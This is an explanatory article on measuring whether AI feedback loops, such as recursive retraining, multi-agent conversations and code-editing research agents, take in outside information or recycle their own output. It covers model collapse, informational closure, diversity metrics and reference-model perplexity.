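# How to Tell Whether an AI Loop Is Taking In New Information or Recycling Its Own Output

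## Closed loops, open loops and what counts as new information

An AI loop is a process in which a system's output becomes part of what it works from next. For example, a language model (a program that predicts text one token, meaning a word or piece of a word, at a time) writes a passage that goes into the next training set, another model's prompt, or a code base that the same model will later edit. Some loops also take in outside material, such as documents, measurements or replies from people, while others only rework what they started with. Both kinds can produce fluent, varied text for as long as they run, so a glance at the output is a poor way to tell them apart.

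A *closed loop* is one whose next output depends only on its own earlier outputs and on fixed parts. A *dry run* is a loop that keeps producing output while taking in no new information. A loop that receives outside input can still be a dry run if that input contains nothing new.

### Three kinds of loop

Take retraining first. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data for round $t$ as a mixture,

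$$D_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,D_0 + \lambda_t\,p_{\theta_t},$$

where $D_0$ is human text, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the text that the current model produces, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of model text. Training on $D_t$ gives the next model, which writes the next batch. If $\lambda_t = 1$ in every round, the process ends with all the probability on a single outcome, and outcome $i$ is the survivor with probability $p_i$. So a toy model that starts out writing "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time ends up writing only "cat" in 70% of runs and only "dog" in the rest. Well before that, the loop loses its *tail*, the rare words, facts and ideas, because each round trains on a sample in which rare things have become a little rarer. Researchers call this *model collapse*. Mixed loops can stay stable, according to Xie and Hu, as long as $\lambda_t$ stays below a bound that varies with the task.

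The formula is the same whether $D_0$ is a stored file of human text or fresh human text collected every round, but only the fresh text makes the loop open. If developers mix in the same stored file every round, the file is a fixed part and the loop is closed, even when half its training data came from people.

A loop can form without any retraining. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a language model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or roles. Each copy worked from a fixed instruction, an assigned identity, the recent dialogue, and a long-term memory that held only earlier parts of the same conversation. A referee program routed the messages and added no content. The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, never changed. Across five models with three runs each, the vocabulary kept growing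 while the meaning of the conversation settled close to where it had begun. Kong and colleagues call this *semantic collapse*, and they saw much the same early movement and later slowing when a single model read its own output back. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) treats conversations between model instances as Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Single conversations vary a lot, but the regularity appears when many are taken together.

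The remaining kind is the research agent that edits code. In the protocol from *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the agent tries one idea per experiment, commits the change, runs a scorecard, keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise resets the code. It stops after 30 experiments or an hour, or earlier if about 15 experiments in a row bring no improvement. It cannot edit the scorecard. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same design in general terms: a training pipeline, a model that proposes edits, an executor that runs the edited pipeline, and a rule that accepts or rejects each edit. One of the paper's loops tunes the training of a small language model, with five minutes of computing per attempt.

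Unlike pure retraining, the code-editing loop gets a score from running a program, not from a model's opinion. He et al. found that the search still narrowed. Over 500 iterations, the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70%, even though the edits stayed as different as ever line by line. The loop is closed if the test data and scorer count as fixed parts of it, and open if they count as outside it. In the second case, every experiment brings in a little information. A keep-or-discard verdict can carry at most one bit, and the score behind it can carry somewhat more.

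### Bits, surprise and distance

Most of the measures that follow start from *surprise*, the negative logarithm of an event's probability before it happened. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. An event with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits.

*Entropy* is average surprise:

$$H(S) = -\sum_i P(s_i)\log_2 P(s_i).$$

*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a fair coin, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands the same way, which has an entropy of 0. Ten equally common claims have an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. High entropy means only that something is unpredictable, so a page of random letters has higher entropy than a page of physics.

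*Perplexity* applies the same idea to a model scoring a text. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits, the average is 2, and the perplexity is $2^2 = 4$. On average, each token was as hard for the model to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model.

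The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares two distributions,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

and gives the extra surprise, on average, of somebody who expects $Q$ when $P$ is what actually happens. Someone who expects "cat" and "dog" equally often and meets only "cat" pays 1 bit extra per word. Someone who expects only "cat" and meets "dog" half the time pays an infinite amount, because they had ruled "dog" out. So the order of the two distributions matters, and it matters most exactly where a model has lost its tail. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, define the information gained from an observation as this divergence between a learner's beliefs before and after it.

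*Mutual information*, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, is the number of bits that knowing $Y$ takes off the uncertainty about $X$. The *conditional* version, $I(X;Y|Z)$, is the number of bits that $Y$ takes off for somebody who already knows $Z$. Biehl, Salge and Polani (2014), in *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure*, read it loosely as what $Y$ can add about $X$ beyond what $Z$ already gives. It is the difference between two uncertainties about $X$, the one left when only $Z$ is known and the one left when $Y$ is known too:

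$$I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) - H(X|Y,Z).$$

What follows depends mostly on the difference between the plain and conditional versions, so here is an example small enough to check by hand. Let a loop's present state $S$ be a fair coin, showing 0 or 1, and let the environment $E$ be another.

| How the next state comes about | Bits that E gives about the next state | Bits that E gives once S is known |
|---|---|---|
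| The loop copies E, and E is a fresh toss | 1 | 1 |
| The loop copies E, and E always equals S | 1 | 0 |
| The next state is 1 if S and E differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, the loop copies its environment exactly but gets no new information from it, because the environment only echoes the loop. In the bottom row, the environment looks useless on its own, but it fully determines the next state for anyone who has seen $S$. An observer who used plain mutual information would get both rows wrong.

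An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The usual measure of distance between two lists is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the distance is 0.2. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), the distance is 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. In Kong and colleagues' conversations, the last 500 rounds were on average 0.192 from the first ten. That figure means little on its own because the scale depends on the embedding model, so they also compared model conversations with Reddit threads of the same topic and length. The human threads moved 0.140 further from their starting point on the same scale.

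### A definition of closure

Bertschinger and colleagues put the idea of a closed system into these terms in 2006. As Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020) restate it in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, the flow of information from an environment into a system is the conditional mutual information between the environment's present state and the system's next state, given the system's present state. The system is *informationally closed* when that flow is zero:

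$$I(S_{\text{next}};\,E \mid S) = 0.$$

In words, once an observer knows the loop's present state, looking at the environment as well does nothing to improve the prediction of what the loop does next. Krakauer and colleagues get to the same quantity by splitting up everything that helps to predict the next state:

$$I(S_{\text{next}};\,S,E) = I(S_{\text{next}};\,S) + I(S_{\text{next}};\,E \mid S).$$

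The formal version of closure attributes to the system whatever its present state can predict and treats the remainder as new information from outside. An observer can then ask how closed a loop is, not just whether it is closed, which Bertschinger counts as an advantage of the formal version in *Autonomy and closure*.

The definition does not require isolation. A system cut off from its environment is trivially closed, but Chang and colleagues also describe a system that only copies its inputs and still counts as closed, because each input determines the next. This is the echo in the middle row of the table. Mutual information measures how well one variable predicts another, but it can't show which causes the other. A loop that reads a hundred documents a day can be informationally closed if its own state already predicts everything it takes from them.

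To apply any of this, an observer has to define $S$, and the choice can change the result. The state is unusually easy to define for the coding loop in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), because each iteration starts from the last committed code and notes, the agent carries no memory between sessions, and the run has no recorded web searches. The state is therefore the committed solver, tools and documentation, while the model, framework, task package and instructions stay fixed. In Kong and colleagues' conversations, the state has to include the long-term memory as well as the recent dialogue. If the observer leaves the memory out, it counts as part of the environment, and a closed conversation appears to take in new information every time an agent recalls something from round 12.

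Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems*, call system boundaries subjective and point out that, strictly speaking, only the whole universe has neither inputs nor outputs. That seems right, and not a serious problem for calling a loop closed, provided the claim comes with a list of what is inside the loop.

Krakauer and colleagues derive a result that helps to catch an incomplete list of what belongs in $S$. If system and environment together form a Markov process and the system is closed, older rounds add nothing to the prediction once the present state is known, so $I(S_{\text{next}};S_{\text{previous}}\mid S)=0$. If older rounds do help, either something is getting in or the observer has left something out of $S$. Passing the test doesn't show that a loop is closed, because an open loop that copies a fresh coin toss every round would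 also pass.

Whether a loop counts as closed also depends on the level of detail at which it is described. Chang and colleagues stress that a process can be noisy in its details and closed at a coarser scale. When a loop reads documents, their exact wording is unpredictable, so if the loop picks up any phrasing, some information nearly always flows in at the level of words, even though there may be no flow at the level of claims. Whoever measures the flow has to choose a level, and claims are usually what matter for the question of recycling.

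The closure formula has a harder problem wherever the boundary is drawn, because it counts noise from outside as inflow in the same way as useful information. Biehl and Kanai study a learner that watches independent random draws and keeps a running count of the outcomes. For a fair coin, 1 bit flows into the learner at every toss, so it never becomes informationally closed. But it very soon learns almost nothing useful from each toss. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, one more head moves its estimate of the probability of heads from 0.5000 to 0.5005. The formula is a sound way to define whether something is arriving, but defining whether it is worth knowing takes something more.

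### What processing cannot add

If a loop really is closed, information theory puts a limit on it. The *data processing inequality* concerns any chain $X \to Y \to Z$ in which $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, and it states that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

Processing $Y$, whether randomly or deterministically, cannot add information about $X$. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and two copyists pass the result along, each getting it wrong one time in ten. The first copyist's note carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. The second copyist works only from that note and writes one that carries 0.32 bits. A better second copyist could have kept the full 0.53 bits, but could not have exceeded that without looking at the coin.

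A closed loop can never hold more information about the outside world than it held at the start, no matter how many rounds it runs. This applies to any fact its designers did not already know, such as last night's rainfall in Lisbon. The loop here includes the model's weights. An agent may mention in round 500 a fact that appeared nowhere in the first 499 rounds. The transcript then holds more information about the world than before, but the loop as a whole has gained none, because the fact came from the weights.

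Because the inequality is not strict, a closed loop need not lose information. Its output need not become less varied either. A loop that adds random words to its text has rising entropy but gains no information about Lisbon. Kong and colleagues offer information-theoretic results only as motivating analogies for semantic collapse. That is about as far as one can take them, because the inequality limits information about an outside variable, not the spread of meanings. The inequality also no longer applies once anything that depends on $X$ enters along the way, even a one-bit verdict.

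The inequality also doesn't measure the work needed to compute a result. The number 8,051 already determines its factors, 83 and 97, so by this accounting a program that finds them adds zero bits, even though it helps anyone who wants the factors. People disagree about whether such results should count as new information, and the inequality does not settle the question.

### New to what?

Part of the trouble is that "new" can mean three things. A claim is *new to the loop* if it appears nowhere in the loop's earlier output. It is *new to the starting model* if the model the loop began with did not already contain it. It is *new to the world* if nobody has it yet.

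Information can be new to the loop, to the starting model or to the world, and it can be new in one sense without being new in the others. If an agent first mentions a fact from its weights in round 500, that fact is new to the loop but not to the model or the world. If a loop reads this morning's newspaper, it takes in facts that are new to the starting model but that thousands of people already know. A fresh instrument reading is new in all three senses. A result can also be new to the world without being important or requiring outside information. For example, the sum of two random twenty-digit numbers is almost certainly new to the world, but it is trivial and a model can compute it without taking anything in.

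Kong and colleagues open with the old argument about machine originality, which conflates these senses. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Babbage's Analytical Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", and Alan Turing asked a century later whether a machine might turn one idea injected from outside into a cascade of others. Those other ideas would be new to the loop by construction. It is much less clear that they would be new to the starting model, since one could argue that they were latent in the machine all along.

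Novelty to the loop is the easiest to check because it requires only the logs. Checking novelty to the starting model requires access to that model and a decision about whether it already "holds" a claim it could derive but would rarely write. Novelty to the world is the hardest to check, and existing methods are rough. He et al. compare each proposed edit with 1.1 million research abstracts published before 2024 and record how close the nearest one is. They treat the result as descriptive only, since an old idea in unusual words will look new, and the comparison leaves out other fields, later work and anything that doesn't appear in an abstract. Novelty to the starting model matters most for judging whether a loop is recycling, with novelty to the loop as a necessary condition.

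### Five test loops

The five loops below are hypothetical examples, not experimental results. Each starts with the same 10 claims and writes 100 claims a round.

| Loop | What arrives each round | The 100 claims it writes | Is it taking in new information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Nothing | The 10 claims, 10 times each, in changing words | No |
| Noisy | Random draws | The 10 claims, 8 times each, and 20 random word strings | Only noise |
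| Fed with repeats | 20 documents that restate the same 10 claims | The same as the closed loop | No |
| Fed with new facts | 20 fresh instrument readings | The 10 claims, 8 times each, and the 20 readings | Yes |
| Closed with a checker | Nothing | The 10 claims, 8 times each, and 20 newly derived theorems | Not from outside |

The checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by set rules. It never changes, so it is a fixed part and the loop around it is closed. The random draws in the noisy loop count as an arrival if their source is outside the boundary. If they came from a random-number generator inside the boundary, started from a stored seed, the loop would be closed but would still write the same sort of text.

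A good measure must separate these deliberately difficult cases. The closed loop and the loop fed with repeats produce the same text, so only their inputs can distinguish them. But checking only whether a loop receives input would group the loop fed with repeats with the loop fed with new facts. Counting alone can't distinguish a string of random words from a rainfall reading or a theorem, because the noisy loop, the loop fed with new facts and the closed loop with a checker all have the same tally of 10 claims that occur 8 times and 20 items that occur once.

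## The case for counting how much variety survives

A loop that works only from its own output can repeat a fact or drop it, but it cannot recover a fact it has dropped. It loses rare facts first, so an observer should count the rare content in every round. A count that keeps falling is a sign that nothing is arriving from outside.

### Why rare content goes first

Suppose a model writes $n$ passages, and each one mentions a particular fact with probability $p$. The chance that none of them mentions it is

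$$(1-p)^n.$$

A fact with probability $p = 0.01$ turns up once on average in $n = 100$ draws, but the chance that it never turns up is $0.99^{100} = 0.366$. For a fact with $p = 0.1$, that chance is about 1 in 38,000.

The next model is trained on those 100 passages and copies their frequencies exactly. If the fact is missing from them, the new model gives it a probability of zero, and so does every model after that. This can happen even though the sampling isn't biased against rare facts. A fact at 1% keeps that share on average, and in some runs it appears twice and rises to 2%. Later rounds can undo that increase, but they can't bring back a fact whose frequency has reached zero.

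Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. If a word appeared $c$ times in the original data, the chance that it still exists after $k$ rounds of copying is at least

$$1 - e^{-c\,g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}.$$

The numbers $g_k$ always lie between $1/k$ and $3/k$. For a word that appeared once, the formula gives a 63% chance of surviving one round, 47% for two rounds and 16% for ten. For a word that appeared ten times, it gives an 82% chance of surviving ten rounds. Adding these chances for all the words gives a lower bound on the average number of distinct words left. Suppose a 100-word text has 5 words that appear ten times each and 50 that appear once. After ten rounds, the bound is about 12 of the 55 distinct words, with 4 from the 5 common words and 8 from the 50 rare ones.

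Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, follow the sum of squared probabilities, $S$, which is the chance that two random draws match. It reaches 1 when only one outcome is left, which they call total collapse. When each model trains only on $n$ samples from the last one, the expected value after $m$ rounds is

$$S_m = 1 - \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^m (1 - S_0).$$

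Ten equally common claims start at $S_0 = 0.1$. With 100 samples a round, $S$ rises to 0.19 after 10 rounds and 0.67 after 100. The same theorem puts the average wait until a single claim remains between 100 and 8,911 rounds. In the paper's simulations, the wait appears to grow roughly in proportion to $n$ rather than $n^2$.

Suresh and colleagues describe forgetting as slow, while Seddik and colleagues describe total collapse as relatively fast, but they disagree less than it sounds because they work at different scales. Seddik and colleagues look at one context at a time (the few tokens just before the next one), so their $n$ is the number of examples of that context, which can be small even in a huge corpus. Suresh and colleagues look at words across a whole corpus, and in their simulations on Wikipedia text each generation wrote a million tokens. At that size, total collapse would take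 something like a million rounds, but the rarest words start to disappear in the first round. This is a good reason to count rare content instead of waiting for the output to look repetitive.

Both results depend on the next model exactly copying the frequencies in its training data. Suresh and colleagues call their distributions "almost toy-like". A neural network usually leaves a little probability on words that its latest training data lacked, so a lost word can sometimes return without new data from outside the loop. The derivation doesn't cover loops with fixed weights, such as Kong and colleagues' conversations, because the weights keep every fact they started with.

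### Counting phrases, then kinds

The simplest measures count phrases. One is Distinct-2, which Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compute alongside their main method in *SIGMA*. It is the number of different word pairs in a text divided by the total number of pairs. "The rain fell and the rain stopped" has six pairs, five of them different, so it scores 0.83. The same calculation works for runs of three or more words (*n-grams*). Longer texts tend to score lower because common pairs recur, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal length.

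Self-BLEU measures overlap between outputs. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a reference text, with a penalty if the text is too short. To calculate self-BLEU, the observer scores each output against all the others and averages the scores, so a high score means little variety. For example, "The rain fell today" shares two of its three word pairs with "The rain fell yesterday". The full score combines matches for sequences of one to four words.

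Both measures depend on phrasing, so the closed test loop would do fairly well on them because it keeps rewording its 10 claims. Line-by-line differences between edits were just as misleading in the research loops that He and colleagues studied. Sorting the output into kinds and then counting the kinds makes more sense.

That raises the question of how much weight a kind that appears once should get next to one that appears fifty times. *Hill numbers*, which ecologists use to count species, leave this as a setting, the order $q$:

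$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

At order 0, the formula gives the number of kinds. At order 1 the exponent is undefined, but as $q$ approaches 1 the formula approaches $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy calculated with natural logarithms. At order 2, it gives one divided by the sum of squared shares, or $1/S$ in the notation of Seddik and colleagues. Each result is an *effective number*, the number of equally common kinds that would give the same diversity, so ten equally common claims score 10 at every order.

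Hill numbers of different orders give different values when the shares are uneven. If one claim makes up 91% of the output and nine others make up 1% each, the Hill numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2 are 10, 1.65 and 1.21. If the nine rare claims then vanish, order 0 falls from 10 to 1, while order 2 falls only from 1.21 to 1. One order can even rise while another falls. Order 0 is the most useful for tracking the tail.

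What the observer counts as a kind also matters. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, apply the order-1 formula to a group of models that train on their pooled output, so a score of 4 means four equally represented models, whatever those models write. With a fixed amount of data, four models had the best average performance over ten rounds, which is a finding about how to organise a loop rather than a measure of how varied its text is.

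Unfortunately, order 0 also depends heavily on how much text the observer reads, because a longer sample turns up more rare kinds. The *Good–Turing estimate* helps with this. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in a sample of $n$ items, then the probability that the next item belongs to a kind not yet seen is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The share of one-offs in a sample, meaning items that are the only one of their kind, estimates how often a further item will be of a new kind. This works because if you take out any one item, the rest of the sample lacks its kind only if that item was a one-off. With 20 one-offs among 100 items, the estimate is 20%. One-offs are also the items most likely to be lost. If a model copies the sample's frequencies and writes another 100 items, it will miss each one-off with probability 0.366, and so lose about seven of the 20 in a single round.

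### Measures built on similarity

Some output, especially pictures, is hard to sort into kinds. *Precision and recall for generative models* instead compare two sets of embeddings, one from reference data and one from the model. In a common version, the observer draws a ball around each reference point that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Precision is the share of generated points that fall inside a ball. Recall is the share of reference points that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the generated points. If the reference set is half cats and half dogs, and the model draws only perfect cats, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. For a loop, the first round can serve as the reference, so that recall measures how much of the original range is left.

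The *Vendi Score* needs no reference set. The observer fills an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ with the similarity of every pair of outputs, usually from 0 to 1, with 1 down the diagonal. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ (numbers that describe how the matrix spreads over independent directions) add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares in the order-1 Hill number:

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

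For two outputs with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The Vendi Score is 2 if the outputs have nothing in common, 1 if they are identical and 1.38 if $s = 0.8$. When every pair of outputs is either identical or unrelated, the Vendi Score and the order-1 Hill number are equal.

SIGMA uses eigenvalues too, though not the same matrix. Gu and colleagues put the embeddings of all the outputs side by side as the columns of a matrix $M$, multiply to get $G = MM^{\top}$, and track

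$$\log\det G = \sum_{j=1}^m \log \lambda_j,$$

where $m$ is the number of entries in each embedding. The determinant is a kind of volume. It is large when the embeddings spread out in every direction and zero when they leave some direction completely empty.

Processing everything that a big loop writes is expensive, so the method works from a sample. Let $G_A$ be the matrix for the observed outputs, and $\beta$ the largest eigenvalue of the matrix for the rest. Then

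$$\det G_A \;\le\; \det G \;\le\; \prod_{i=1}^m \left(\lambda_i(G_A) + \beta\right).$$

The left side holds because extra outputs can't reduce the volume, and the right side allows for the worst that the unseen outputs could add. Since the observer doesn't know $\beta$, SIGMA replaces it with a cap, the number of unseen outputs times the largest squared length that an embedding can have. A second estimate assumes that the unseen outputs resemble the sample and simply scales up:

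$$\det G \approx \left(\frac{n}{n_A}\right)^m \det G_A,$$

where $n_A$ is the size of the sample and $n$ the total. The error in the logarithm is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_A}$ when the total is much larger than the sample. Multiplying the loop's output by ten therefore doesn't mean that the observer needs ten times the sample.

To test this, Gu and colleagues trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, for 50 generations on model-written continuations of 1,000 passages of software documentation. The human passages served only as prompts and never changed, so this was a closed loop. One version restarted from the original weights each generation, and the other continued from the previous generation's weights. Every generation answered the same prompts, and the same encoder turned each answer into 384 numbers.

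The scaled-up measure fell by 151 with restarts and by 1,537 when the weights carried over. Spread over 384 directions, these drops mean that the typical eigenvalue (the geometric mean) shrank to about two-thirds of its starting value with restarts and to about 1/55 without them. The worst-case measure fell by 142 with restarts but only by 2.4 without them, and it jumped around generation 20, just as the collapse was speeding up.

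Gu and colleagues treat a gap between the two measures as an early warning, but the simpler explanation seems to be that the worst-case bound is too loose to help, since an upper bound can stay high however severe the collapse. The scaled-up measure looks more useful because it dropped well before repeated phrases came to dominate the text, though the evidence comes from one small model and one subject area. Neither measure depends on whether the text makes sense, so any noise that scatters the embeddings would also raise the volume.

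### Forecasting the loss of a rare mode

The measures so far detect a loss only after it has happened. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, try to predict it without running the whole loop at every setting. They define a rare region of the data and, inside it, a core of the most typical rare examples. In their main tests, each round trains a new model on 128 examples. Some are fresh real data, and the rest come from the previous model, some with random noise added. A run fails if, after six rounds, the model gives the core less than half its original share.

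The forecast has three steps. Given what one model produces, the number of rare examples in the next training set follows an exact law, the sum of three multinomial draws (for fresh, clean synthetic and noisy synthetic examples). Next, Zhang and colleagues train many separate models for one generation each, on sets with known numbers of rare examples, and record what those models produce. Chaining the two together gives the risk of failure after six rounds,

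$$R = \mu\, P_0 P_1 \cdots P_5\, h.$$

Here $\mu$ is the starting distribution of rare counts, each $P$ gives the probabilities of moving from one count to another in a round, and $h$ is the chance of failure for each final count.

Zhang and colleagues finalized their forecasts before running any of the test loops. For a small diffusion model on two-dimensional data, their forecasts of the core's risk had an average error of 2.6 percentage points across 42 settings. A version that ignored the effect of the added noise on the model was off by 13.0 points. Nine of the ten model types tested had average errors of 5.7 points or less. The tenth, a diffusion variant called DDIM, had an error of 16.4 points because its behaviour kept drifting from round to round in a way that one generation of training couldn't reveal. The method is also not quite "single-generation", because it still needs some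 short pilot loops, up to five rounds deep, to supply realistic examples for the one-generation models.

Their experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories, matters more for the argument about counting. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The added noise had pushed other items into the "bag" category and typical bags away from its centre. Someone who only counted bags would have missed the loss. The loop was receiving fresh real examples in every round, so falling variety doesn't prove that a loop is closed.

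### Claims as the unit

For text, the natural unit to count is the claim. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) prompted 27 language models about 155 topics, from democracy to K-pop, using 200 templates, and collected 1.7 million answers. A language model then split the answers, three sentences at a time, into 70 million separate claims.

To group the claims, a second model checked whether each one implied, and was implied by, any of the six most similar claims already in the collection. Claims that implied each other went into the same cluster. Wright and colleagues then computed the order-1 Hill number over the clusters, which they call Hill–Shannon diversity. Comparing equal numbers of answers would understate how much more varied one model is than another, because the more varied model has more rare claims left to find after the same number of prompts. To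 correct for this, they used a refinement of Good–Turing estimation to estimate how much of each model's range a sample had covered, then trimmed the samples to the same coverage.

Requiring implication in both directions separates contradictory claims that embeddings can rate as nearly identical. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have an embedding similarity of 0.94. At that similarity, the Vendi Score would count the two as 1.14 claims. Wright and colleagues also tried a measure based only on the average similarity between answers, and it showed little change between older and newer models.

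Their own method showed that newer releases made more varied claims than older ones in every model family except Qwen, with the biggest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5, both from 2025. GPT-5 had the highest average among the models, at 2,621 effective claims per topic, but a baseline of up to 40 web pages from an ordinary search reached 3,110. Models averaged 940 effective claims without search results and about 657 more with them. Small models made more varied claims than large ones.

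The rise counts against the idea that each new generation of models must be narrower than the last. It isn't a test of model collapse, because the developers changed the data, the training methods and much else between releases, and nobody ran a closed loop. The score also goes up when a model invents things, since each distinct false claim adds to the variety. Wright and colleagues say users should weigh diversity together with factuality and relevance.

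Clustering errors can also inflate the count. A model judge found that about 14% of the unclustered claims it checked belonged in an existing cluster. Suppose the same process left 14 of the closed test loop's 100 claims unclustered, although all 100 were rewordings of the original 10. The order-0 count would rise from 10 to 24 and the order-1 count from 10 to 15.7, even though the loop had produced no new claims.

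### The five test loops

Suppose instead that the clustering is perfect. The closed loop and the loop fed with repeats each write 10 claims with a 10% share apiece, so both score 10 at every order. The other three loops have 10 claims at 8% and 20 items at 1%, which gives

$$D_0 = 30, \qquad D_1 = e^{-0.8\ln 0.08 \,-\, 0.2\ln 0.01} \approx 19, \qquad D_2 = \frac{1}{10(0.08)^2 + 20(0.01)^2} \approx 15.2.$$

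The table adds the Good–Turing estimate and precision and recall against the 10 starting claims. For precision and recall, a claim falls inside a ball only if it is an exact match in meaning.

| Loop | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Good–Turing unseen share | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Fed with repeats | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy | 30 | 19 | 15.2 | 20% | 0.8 | 1 |
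| Fed with new facts | 30 | 19 | 15.2 | 20% | 0.8 | 1 |
| Closed with a checker | 30 | 19 | 15.2 | 20% | 0.8 | 1 |

Recall is 1 in every row, so none of these loops has lost any of its starting claims. The argument from lost rare content therefore doesn't apply, even to the two closed loops.

The higher scores show that the output contains something besides the original claims, but not whether it is noise, readings or theorems. Running more rounds won't distinguish them either. If the 20 extra items are different each time, ten rounds together contain 210 kinds in all three loops.

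A claim-level method might filter out the crudest noise. Wright and colleagues instructed their claim-splitting model to return nothing when a passage makes no statement about the topic, so it would probably discard strings of random words, and the noisy loop's score would drop back to 10. But if the noisy loop wrote made-up rainfall figures in proper sentences, the method would count them as claims, and the loop would again score 30, 19 and 15.2, the same as a loop that reads a real rain gauge.

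## The case for scoring output with an earlier model

Counting gives an invented rainfall figure the same weight as a real one, and it doesn't measure whether the loop could have written either figure without outside input. A language model can help estimate that, because it assigns a probability to any text. An observer can keep a frozen copy of the model the loop started from and use it as a *reference model* to score every round. The argument is that if the output keeps getting more predictable to the reference model, the loop is taking in nothing that model couldn't already have produced.

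### How much a predictable text can hold

The argument has a solid core. Let $X$ be a round's output, $E$ any event outside the loop, and $q(X)$ the probability that the reference model gives the output. Then

$$I(X;E) \;\le\; H(X) \;\le\; \text{average of } -\ln q(X).$$

The output can't carry more information about an outside event than its own entropy. The average surprise under a fixed model is never below that entropy, because wrong probabilities can only raise the average. So the average surprise is an upper limit on how much information a round can have taken in. Surprise is calculated here with natural logarithms, so its unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits.

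*Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2026) reports widely different perplexities for two documents scored by Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters: 1.6 for a Wikipedia passage on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and 44.5 for the abstract of a computational linguistics paper. A loop whose output stayed at a perplexity of 1.6 could take in at most about 680 bits per 1,000 tokens, compared with about 5,500 bits at a perplexity of 44.5.

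The ceiling applies to the total, and the average per token can mislead. Suppose a loop switches from prose to a table of rainfall readings, where each line has ten tokens and only one digit changes. With the earlier lines in view, the reference model might assign a surprise of 0.1 nats to each fixed token and 2.3 nats to the changing digit, an average of 0.32 nats per token. If the prose averaged 2 nats per token, the text has become far more predictable, yet each line now brings in 2.3 nats of information about the weather.

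People wrote the Wikipedia passage, so it would be outside input for a loop, but Llama2-7B had very probably seen the same material in training. Gambetta and colleagues found that Wikipedia text in general scored close to the model's own output, and well below news articles and research abstracts. A low score for such text correctly indicates that it isn't new to the starting model, but would wrongly suggest that the loop had taken in nothing from outside.

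### Nine generations under the first model's eye

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues scored a retraining loop this way in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They started with OPT-125M, the small model that Gu and colleagues also used, and trained it further on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. This fine-tuning cut the model's perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34.

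The fine-tuned model was then given each 64-token block of the training set and generated the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the real one. It used five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step instead of drawing words at random. The next model trained on the artificial text and generated its own, and so on for nine generations. Shumailov and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

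This produces two perplexities that are easy to confuse. The first scores the later models on real Wikipedia text. It got worse by 20 to 28 points when the training data included no original text, but only slightly worse when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original. Keeping some human data became the standard remedy in later papers, according to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025). Both loops were closed by the definition used here, since the 10% came from a stored file.

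For the second perplexity, which is the measure at issue here, the first fine-tuned model scores the text that later models write. Shumailov and colleagues plotted these scores as histograms for six of the generations. Most of the text moved toward low perplexity, so later models increasingly wrote what the first model would have been likely to write. But a long tail of very high scores also grew, from text that the first model would practically never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues attributed the tail to errors that had built up over the generations.

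In one of their sample outputs, for example, the ninth-generation model followed a prompt about the building of medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The list is unexpected after that prompt, but once it has started, each item is easy to predict.

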